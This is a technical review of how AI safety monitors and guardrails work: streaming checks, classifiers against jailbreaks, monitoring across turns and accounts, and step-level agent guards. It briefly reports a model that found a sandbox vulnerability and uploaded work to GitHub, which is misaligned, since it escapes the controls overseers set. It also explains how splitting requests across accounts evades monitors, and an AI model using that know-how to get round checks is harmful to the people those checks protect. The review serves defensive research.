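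A single check at the end also adds only 36 milliseconds, but if the system holds the text back until then, the user sees nothing while the answer is being written. At 20 tokens per second, a 160-token answer takes eight seconds. With the buffer, the first ten tokens would appear after about half a second. The time an answer takes to finish doesn't reflect this difference, though showing text sooner is the main reason to stream.

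Stopping unsafe answers early also saves some computing time. Across five benchmarks, *SentGuard*'s monitor first flagged unsafe answers after processing an average of 5% to 27% of their text, and stopping there would save 64 to 451 tokens per answer. Few answers in ordinary traffic are unsafe, though, so these savings would offset little of the computing time spent on checking.

#### Can the guard keep up?

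For checks at every token, *Predict, Don't React* compares the guard's speed with that of the model it monitors:

ρ = time for one guard decision / time for the model to write one token

If ρ is below 1, the decision arrives before the model produces another token. Otherwise, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 more tokens may reach the user first, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up.

| Guard | Time per decision | ρ with an 8-billion-parameter model | ρ with a 70-billion-parameter model |
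|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard built on Gemma 3, 0.3 billion parameters | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| StreamGuard built on Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| StreamGuard built on Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

The smaller generator needed 9.8 milliseconds per token and the larger one 99.2. All the guards kept up on average, but the largest had only 0.3 milliseconds to spare with the smaller generator, so a slightly slow check could let another token through. The measurements used a standard research library, and commercial serving software could speed up both the guard and the generator.

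The formula for extra tokens covers one check at a time. A guard that took twice as long per token as the generator and checked every token in order would fall further and further behind. When the generator had written 1,000 tokens, the guard would be 500 behind, so exposure would increase with depth. To keep up, the guard would have to check every second token or process several at once.

Even an instant check leaves exposure if the monitor needs several harmful tokens before it detects the harm. Smoothing and waiting for two flags in a row both add to this lag. A ratio below 1 shows only that the system can act promptly once the monitor reaches a decision.

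### Settings in commercial products

Commercial services often come with a default trade-off between delay and exposure. By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, buffers text, checks it, and releases it in chunks. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, developers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which releases tokens immediately and checks them in the background. A warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 250 tokens of English.

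Microsoft (2023) at first required customers to apply for approval to use the asynchronous option, which is now open to all of them. Microsoft recommends that applications using this option remove or hide text after a late warning, though the user may already have read it.

Amazon Bedrock, a similar service, also checks before release by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in which users may see inappropriate text until the scan finishes and the system blocks later chunks. This mode can't mask sensitive information such as personal details, presumably because masking has to happen before the text leaves the system.

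For agents built on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about 12 tokens. A 3,000-character answer would need about 60 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the checks would stop 5.8% of harmless answers. Developers can choose a longer interval, which produces larger chunks and fewer checks.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to AI applications, exposes more of these settings. Its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens of overlap. The first check reads tokens 1 to 200, and the second reads tokens 151 to 400, although the user receives each token only once. The overlap lets the guard read a sentence that crosses a chunk boundary, but each check after the first must read 25% more text.

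| Product and setting | Text per check | When the user sees it | Possible exposure before a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | One buffer | After the check | None, if the filter catches the harm |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | Varies | Before the check | Up to about 1,000 characters |
| Bedrock Guardrails, default | One or more chunks | After the check | None, if the guardrail catches the harm |
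| Bedrock Guardrails, asynchronous | Varies | Before the check | Until the scan finishes |
| NeMo Guardrails, streaming default | 200 new tokens, 50 earlier ones | Before the check | About 200 tokens, plus any written during the check |
| NeMo Guardrails, "low-latency" example | 50 new tokens, 20 earlier ones | Before the check | About 50 tokens, plus any written during the check |
| NeMo Guardrails, "safety-first" example | 300 new tokens, 75 earlier ones | After the check | None, if the guard catches the harm |

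NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context. It warns that 128-token chunks reduce delay but may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary. It also states that checking chunk by chunk keeps partial answers from exposing unsafe content. That is true only if each chunk is checked before release, but the configuration it recommends releases text first. The post acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user when a check fails.

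When streaming is off, the NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks the complete answer before anyone sees it. Developers who turn streaming on to make an application feel faster may not realize that the toolkit will then release text before checking it, unless they also change the "stream_first" setting.

The default is attractive because users see text sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, over 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off. But the streaming runs released text before checking it, so they don't show how fast the safer setting would be. With the "safety-first" example, a model writing 80 tokens per second would take 3.75 seconds to fill the first 300-token chunk, and for shorter answers, the user would wait as long as without streaming.

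## What a check misses when it sees only a fragment

Overlapping chunks let a monitor read a sentence that crosses a boundary, but harmful meaning can spread over much more text. Suppose one answer gives a private person's employer, another the street where they live, and another the time they go running. A monitor that reads each answer alone has little reason to stop any of them, although a stranger could combine them to find that person. Lowering the monitor's threshold would mostly stop harmless answers, because people ask for each of these facts for ordinary reasons.

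If the pieces lie within one exchange, a monitor needs the prompt to put them together. If they are spread across successive requests in one conversation, it needs the conversation so far. If they are spread across separate sessions and accounts, it needs a record of what many users have asked.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

Anthropic's earlier safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and the answer classifier had no access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. One broke up a harmful request inside a longer text and left the model to reassemble it. The other produced answers whose meaning was clear only to someone who had read the prompt.

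Anthropic then tried an exchange classifier, a single model that keeps judging the answer together with the prompt as the answer grows. Red-teamers, who attack a system to help its developers find weaknesses, looked for one method that would extract detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it extracted answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

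| System | Model it protected | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% |

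The rate of vulnerabilities found fell by about half when a single exchange classifier read the prompt and answer together. With so few vulnerabilities, the drop could easily be due to chance. If both systems were equally weak and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three exchange-based systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 22.

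The time spent finding attacks supports the same conclusion, but with even fewer cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers answered all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The only serious attack on the final system took 30 hours, but neither it nor any other attack in roughly 1,700 hours of trying answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack on the first cascade that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

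Anthropic's researchers don't think the difference in protected models matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier and also saw more context, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and context. The later systems also used newer classifiers, and their red-teamers worked with different questions and bounty terms. Reading the prompt very plausibly helps, since some answers make no sense without it, but these counts don't measure how much.

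### Successive requests in one conversation

An exchange classifier can still miss a harmful task if the user spreads it over several turns. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites human red-teamers who succeeded more than 70% of the time over multiple turns, against defences that let through fewer than 10% of single-turn attacks. Reading the whole dialogue helps catch such attacks. The moderator in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%.

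*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how access to the conversation history affects monitoring. The researchers took 582 harmful tasks that a 2025 study of lightweight sequential monitors had already split into three to 13 harmless-looking requests each, and added 583 harmless tasks in the same form. A Gemma 4 model played an agent carrying out the requests and simulated the agent's tools. The researchers then gave monitors different views of the resulting conversations.

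They also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the overall goal. The median span between those two points was ten messages.

| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
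| The whole conversation, for its combined intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

With the full history, the monitor missed 4% of harmful conversations instead of 22%. But its first alarm was well timed in only 17% of them. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. This was partly because the monitor also scored the user's messages, so it tended to fire on the request just before the agent's first harmful step. As with streaming monitors, an early alarm may still correctly predict harm.

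All these rates allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, far too many for a system that blocks people automatically. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same conversations they scored. Choosing them on separate data lowered the well-timed share by about 12 percentage points on average. A wide view helps only if the monitor looks for the right thing. The monitor that judged combined intent did no better than chance when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user.

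Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as errors because nothing harmful was going to happen. That is right for a monitor whose job is to stop the agent, but a team reviewing accounts may want to look at a user who has just worked through most of a harmful task, whether or not the agent refused.

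A specialised classifier can be more accurate than a general model with instructions. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained one at the security company Zscaler and tested it on 14,038 conversations. It had 95.9% precision and 92.1% recall, and it raised half as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tried.

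Precision depends on how common attacks are, though. If half the test conversations were attacks, 95.9% precision would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 3.9% of the harmless ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

### Requests across sessions and accounts

A user can remove the history these monitors rely on by opening a new conversation. If the requests still come from one account, the provider can keep a record for that account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this approach on dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions that an attacker's model had split into smaller ones.

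Llama Guard 3 was poor at separating single pieces of dangerous questions from pieces of permissible ones, with an AUROC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of such pieces raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. Evidence from several requests seems to help most when the model can reason about how they fit together.

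An attacker with several accounts can avoid a record of this kind. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that at modest false-alarm rates an ordinary monitor caught essentially all cybersecurity tasks split up within one conversation, but only 20% of those spread over several accounts. Their own monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group collects several moderately suspicious requests, or when one request alone scores high, a language model reviews the related requests together to determine whether they belong to one harmful project.

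The researchers hid these projects in simulated traffic and counted a project as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of projects while blocking something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%.

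Pooling evidence clearly helped, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% is still high. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of harmful requests, and the advantage had already narrowed when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to one. The method looks better suited to choosing cases for human review than to blocking users automatically.

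*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates without using account information. TwinGate turns each request into a list of numbers, using a network trained to place parts of the same harmful project close together, and blocks a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. A second network, without this training, compares the literal meaning of requests. When it finds a near-copy of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats the earlier verdict, so that a common harmless question doesn't become suspicious through repetition. TwinGate blocked at least one request in 77% of new harmful projects and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

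### When nothing connects the requests

In a later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They point out that a set of answers is dangerous because one person can combine them, which happens outside the service. Suppose three new accounts ask for three parts of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker or to three programmers with unrelated projects. If the requests are the same in both cases, no monitor that reads only the requests can tell the cases apart.

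Stopping the attacker then means stopping some of the programmers. Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible result for a monitor that recognises perfectly what each request provides but can't tell who will combine the answers. When the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

1 − B / D,

where B is the average number of harmless requests the monitor blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The attack rate can't go below zero.

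In one version of their test, 91 tasks had 365 parts in total, with one harmless request for each part. Blocking one part is enough to ruin a task, so D is 91, or 24.9% of the harmless requests. If the monitor may block only 1% of those requests, B is 3.65 and the attacks still succeed 96% of the time.

A monitor does better if harmless requests come from groups of users that the service recognises, while the attacker always appears as a newcomer. In the most favourable case, blocking 0.8% of harmless requests was enough to stop every attack, but only if the attacker never retried. With 1% of harmless requests blocked, the best possible monitor would let through 37% of attacks if the attacker could try each part twice, and 92% with sixteen tries per part.

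Sun and colleagues also tested eight existing kinds of monitor, including TwinGate and a version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts. They allowed each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, every monitor within those limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second, and TwinGate's setting blocked nothing.

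The later test's results differ from TwinGate's original ones largely because of the harmless requests. For every part of an attack, that test included at least ten harmless requests for the same working code. In ordinary traffic, some parts of a harmful project may be rare enough to stand out, and a monitor could then do much better. Nobody has published data on how often this happens. The tasks were also synthetic programming exercises, and the researchers had to adapt some of the monitors to a common format. The theoretical result doesn't depend on those adaptations, but it assumes that harmless users make the same requests in the same way.

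### The costs of a wider view

Reading more text takes more computation. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, lets every token draw on every other, so the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, Hu and colleagues estimate about 37.7 million pairs per layer. Reading each turn separately needs only about 1.6 million. Their classifier reads the turns separately, then compares short summaries of them, looking back at individual words where necessary. The monitor in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues saves work by calling its language model only for suspicious groups, which adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

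These savings can discard evidence. Hu and colleagues' classifier keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it loses an incriminating request at the start of a longer conversation. A record of an account's most recent prompts has the same weakness, which is why the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues kept the most suspicious ones. Even then, mixing many harmless prompts in with the harmful ones raised the rate of false alarms. In the 2026 study, the share of harmful requests flagged rose as the earlier part of the conversation grew to between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, then stopped rising.

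A monitor that waits for several pieces before acting lets the early ones through. TwinGate first stepped in at request 2.65 on average, after the user had received between one and two answers. Requiring a match with three earlier requests instead of one delayed this to request 4.11 and cut the share of projects it stopped from 77% to 51%. The defence in *THRD* (2026) judges each answer only after the user has it and applies the verdict at the next turn. *THRD* justifies this delay on the grounds that one partly helpful answer is rarely the whole harm. That reasoning fails when the last answer completes the task, since there may be no next turn.

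The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. TwinGate needs no names or account details, but it stores a representation of every request from every user. A monitor that links accounts must also store identifying information for as long as an attacker might take to finish. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably or making new ones harder to create, and acknowledge that such measures restrict access. These measures would shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous as well as attackers.

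### What an attacker loses by splitting a task

Splitting a task makes it harder to do well. Anthropic tested two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, using difficult science questions on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49.0% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second roughly 85%. Because the two results differ so much, someone may find another attack that lowers the score less.

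Programs also get worse when their parts come from separate requests. Sun and colleagues started with 491 tasks that a model had divided up, and only 262 (53%) produced parts that worked and fitted together. Each request was tried only once, so an attacker who retried would presumably do better.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 study included 50 dangerous biology questions, chosen so that strong models without safeguards agreed on the answers and weak models usually got them wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 nearly always refused and got only 1.3% right. A weak model that sent GPT-5 smaller questions and combined the replies got 50.6% right, though some of that came from guessing, since the questions were multiple choice. Even so, the attacker lost about half of what an unrestricted model could provide but still gained a great deal over working unaided, which is the more important comparison for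 an attacker. On harmless questions, which the strong model would answer directly, splitting only lowered accuracy.

The 2026 study found a similar gain on hard cybersecurity exercises. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone, but it solved 37% to 40% when it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that each saw only a small part of the task. Having to split up a task is therefore a real handicap, but it gives little protection against someone whose alternative is a much less capable model.

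### Evidence from real misuse

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work. The attackers gave Claude small tasks, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein told VentureBeat, in *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*, that each query looked legitimate alone and that investigators saw the pattern only when they looked at the queries together.

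This shows that skilled attackers do use the gap between checks, and that a provider can find them by combining evidence from separate sessions. It also shows the harm of finding them late, because Qasim (2025) reports that the attackers had already breached a small number of organisations. It doesn't show that an automatic monitor would have stopped them sooner without too many false alarms. Security staff legitimately ask for many of the same small tasks.

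In other cases, it is less clear that anyone was trying to avoid a check. Brown and colleagues' 2025 study cites a man who asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and fireworks law before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. It also cites people who used language models for each stage of fraudulent job applications. Both cases fit the pattern of requests that are harmless separately but harmful together. But people normally ask about a project one question at a time, so separate questions are not evidence that someone planned to evade detection. A monitor has to deal with the pattern whether or not it is deliberate, though someone who isn't hiding is more likely to stay on one account, where a simple record of past requests could work.

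Misuse has continued since then. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals that the company disrupted over six months. One of them, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign, targeted more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Such reports can include only the operations that a provider noticed. An attacker who escaped notice by spreading requests over unconnected accounts would not appear in them, so they don't show how common such misuse is or what share of it the existing checks catch.

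## Monitoring agents step by step or over the whole run

An agent can spread harm over many actions in one task, much as a user can spread it over many requests. Actions within a single run are easy to connect, though, because the software around the agent can record every tool call and its result. A monitor's designer has to decide how much of that record the monitor should read, and whether it can wait until the run ends.

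### One export, judged three ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to send last month's sales figures to an outside accountant. The spreadsheet also lists customers' home addresses, which the accountant isn't allowed to see. In one run, the agent deletes the address column, saves the file as "sales.csv" and sends it. In another, it skips the deletion. Both runs end with the same call, which sends "sales.csv" to the accountant.

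| What the monitor judges | What it can learn about the export | When the verdict comes |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | Nothing that separates the two runs | Before the file leaves |
| The action with the history so far | Whether the agent removed the addresses | Before the file leaves |
| The finished trajectory | The same, plus anything that happened later | After the file has left |

A monitor that checks only the export call must allow both exports or block both. If one run in 20 skips the deletion, blocking every export stops 19 harmless ones for each harmful one. Reading the history works here only because the decisive evidence came before the export. If the agent later erased the record of the transfer, only a monitor that read those later steps could detect it.

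OpenAI argues that checks on single actions are no longer enough for models that work on their own for hours or days, because they can't track the intent of the whole run. One of its models spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded work to the code-hosting site GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A control that blocks one attempt does little to stop an agent that keeps trying others, and many of those attempts may look like ordinary troubleshooting.

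### The last step at which a stop still helps

Stopping a long answer late usually still limits the harm, because the reader gets less of it. But an agent can do all the harm in one step. For example, nobody can recall a file once a stranger has downloaded it, so a check that correctly flags the action afterward can only prevent further damage.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three points in a harmful run. The signal, s, is the first step at which the risk is visible. The boundary, b, is the step that breaks the rules. The last preventable step, h, is the latest one at which an intervention still averts the harm. They always come in the order

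s ≤ b ≤ h.

In the export example, the signal might be a plan that leaves out the deletion. The boundary could be saving the full spreadsheet to a folder for outgoing files, if company rules forbid that. The last preventable step would be the send command, where a monitor can still prevent the harm only if it judges the command before it runs, rather than reading the result afterward.

All three points can fall on the same step, which leaves no time for a slow monitor. The position of h also depends on the agent's surroundings. Backups make a deletion reversible, and a mail system that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes gives a monitor ten more minutes. A developer can therefore allow more time for a verdict without improving the monitor.

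### A guard trained on whole runs

Many agent guards were trained to judge finished trajectories. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such guards could also judge single steps. They averaged F1 over three benchmarks of complete trajectories and two of individual actions judged in context.

| Model | F1 on trajectories | F1 on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without guard training | 63.3 | 69.2 |
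| AgentDoG, the same model trained on trajectories | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard, a guard for individual tool calls | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 84.4 | 83.3 |

Training on trajectories improved AgentDoG by 14.5 points on trajectories but made it 8.1 points worse on steps. The detailed scores suggest that it flagged far too many safe steps. On one step benchmark, its accuracy was 51.2% and its F1 was 66.6, close to the 50.0% and 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging every action in a set where half were unsafe. AgentDoG's F1 on that benchmark was slightly higher than the untrained model's, although its accuracy was 21 points lower, so F1 alone understates how much worse it became.

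The training labels probably explain this. A trajectory is labeled unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, so a guard trained on these labels learns to react to danger anywhere in the record. A step-level guard, however, must sometimes judge a step safe even though the record contains danger. For example, an agent may read an email with a malicious instruction, ignore it, and then take a safe action.

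StepGuard learns this distinction from groups of related training runs. In the first run, the agent takes an unsafe action at a known step. Two others share its history up to that step, but in one the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A fourth, separate run uses the same tools for a harmless purpose, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

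Training on labels for unfinished runs also helped StepGuard judge finished ones, raising its average F1 on trajectories from 82.0 to 83.4 at an intermediate stage of training. In these experiments, learning from steps transferred to trajectories better than the reverse. The final scores of 83.3 and 84.1 come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that steps are easier to judge than trajectories.

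Zheng and colleagues also put StepGuard in front of a working agent to check each tool call before it ran. On two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the average attack success rate fell by 77.3%, from about 23% to about 5%, while the agent's success on harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful work directly, StepGuard cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the guard.

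### Learning from the few steps that matter

Harmful runs consist mostly of harmless steps, which makes it harder to train a monitor to judge each step. If a set of runs has 95 steps where the monitor should let the agent continue and five where it should intervene, a monitor that never intervenes is right 95% of the time. If training weights every step equally, the five steps that require intervention contribute only 5% of the training signal.

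Gu and colleagues give each class half of the total weight. With 95 routine steps and five intervention steps, each intervention step would count 19 times as much as a routine one. (The actual method also averages within tasks and runs, so the ratio varies.)

The monitor can let an action run, ask for clarification or stop the action, and its reward depends on the stage of the run. Before any signal, continuing earns +1 and the other choices earn −1. Between the signal and the boundary, asking earns +1, stopping +0.5 and continuing −1. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns a positive reward. Training then compares each response with others that the monitor gave at exactly the same point:

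advantage = score of this response − average score of the other responses.

Suppose a monitor gives four responses between the signal and the boundary. One asks a question, one stops the run, and two let it continue. Their scores are 1, 0.5, −1 and −1. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, which gives 1.5, 0.83, −1.17 and −1.17. A mistake later in the run doesn't affect these numbers. With a single reward for the whole run, a late miss would also penalize the monitor for correctly letting the early steps through.

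A monitor trained this way could still learn to interrupt too often. Gu and colleagues therefore have it write rules about its recurring false alarms, such as when an action that looks suspicious is permitted. The researchers keep a rule only if it dismisses at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of a set of similar real violations. They use these rules to guide later training.

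They tested the result on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks. In the table, a harmful run counts as missed if the monitor did not intervene by the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
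| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |

The smaller StepSafe model beats StepGuard on both measures. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG miss very few harmful runs but interrupt most harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, built to judge message content, misses nearly half of the harmful runs, presumably because many of them contain no harmful message.

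The equal weighting's contribution is uncertain. In a comparison of training methods from the same starting model, ordinary step-by-step rewards produced a miss rate of 34.8% and a false-stop rate of 25.7%. The new method produced rates of 26.4% and 29.9%, so part of the improvement in catching harm came with more false stops. The new method also changed the reward schedule and the comparison between responses, and no single result isolates the effect of the weighting.

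StepSafe seems to use the history of a run, not just the topic of the task. Gu and colleagues compared safe and unsafe runs of the same task in 327 pairs. The smaller model judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs and flagged both in 16.5%. Its timing was less precise. In harmful runs, it first intervened at the last preventable step or one step earlier 59.1% of the time, two or more steps earlier 19.5% of the time, and too late or never 21.3% of the time.

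### Whether, when and why to intervene

A monitor can stop an agent at the right moment for the wrong reason. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether a monitor intervenes, when, and which risk it names. The benchmark has 1,139 simulated runs, with hazards in 13 categories. In one run, the agent learns that some files are tagged as critical assets, then bypasses a confirmation and deletes them in bulk.

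Each run has an earliest-signal turn, when the first sign of risk appears, and a trigger turn, after which the harm is irreversible. A monitor gets full credit only if it intervenes at or after the earliest-signal turn but before the trigger turn, and names the exact category of risk.

| Model used as monitor | Right time and right risk | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
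| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 29.7% | 25.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

The best score, GPT-4o's 40.7%, depends on more than timing. GPT-4o was neither too early nor too late in 68.2% of runs, but in over a quarter of all runs it failed the strict test for another reason, such as naming the wrong risk. On timing alone, the small Qwen model did better than GPT-4o. The 16 models are also fairly old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do.

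On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before any sign of risk had appeared and almost none too late. When the researchers replaced words naming a hazard with neutral ones, the open models lost much of their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept theirs. Many of the early stops may therefore be reactions to alarming words, as with some streaming monitors.

Every run in *PASTABench* leads to a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a harmless run. Its timing figures also aren't comparable with those from Gu and colleagues' tests, because it counts an intervention on the trigger turn as late, while in their tests a monitor can still block the harmful call at that step.

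### Signals inside the model

A guard's written verdict may also fail to reflect what the guard has detected. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built pairs of trajectories with the same messages and final action. The only difference was that, in the unsafe version, they removed information from the description of the tool the agent called. The written verdicts of three guard models distinguished the safe and unsafe versions no better than chance.

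The models' internal states did separate the safe and unsafe trajectories. In the best layer of the best guard, a simple linear measure ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in 94% of pairs, and in one general-purpose model the figure was 98%. When the researchers changed the description of a tool that the agent never called, the measure was close to chance, as it should be. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the last one, where the guard produces its verdict.

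The direction for unsafe tool use was also almost unrelated to the one for harmful content, which helps explain why a guard trained to recognise harmful messages does poorly on agents. A probe can weight both directions. Jiao and Anderson trained a probe on the internal states of Qwen3-4B as it processed complete trajectories. Its macro-F1 averaged 80.7 across six benchmarks, and a version that combined several layers reached 86.2. AgentDoG, the best open guard in the comparison, averaged 62.3.

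Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it. The simple probe averaged 62.6 and the combined version 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. On the benchmark that had supplied the tool-description pairs, the simple probe's score fell from 77.5 to 41.7. The internal signal is real, but much of what a probe learns seems to come from the particular style of each benchmark.

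In these tests, the model read recorded trajectories, mostly from existing benchmarks. A monitor can also use probes to read the agent's own states as it works. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

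### Finding where an injected instruction took hold

Checking a finished run is too late to prevent the harm, but it can guide the clean-up. An operator who learns only that an agent was compromised doesn't know which actions to reverse or which source to stop trusting. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a small model to identify both in cases of prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read.

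DriftNet reads the log of a run and labels each step as benign, as the point where an injected instruction entered, as hijacked, or as carrying an injection that the agent resisted. It also takes the user's contacts as input, because forwarding a document to a colleague and forwarding it to a stranger can look the same in the log. It doesn't need access to the agent's internal states, so it can work with closed models.

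The benchmark contains 12,536 trajectories and 71,024 labelled steps. On the held-out part, DriftNet found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It raised no alarm on the 218 runs where the agent had resisted the injection, and it wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. It caught 93.2% of delayed attacks, in which the agent takes several harmless steps between reading the injected instruction and acting on it. A simpler detector trained on the same data caught 17.1% of them.

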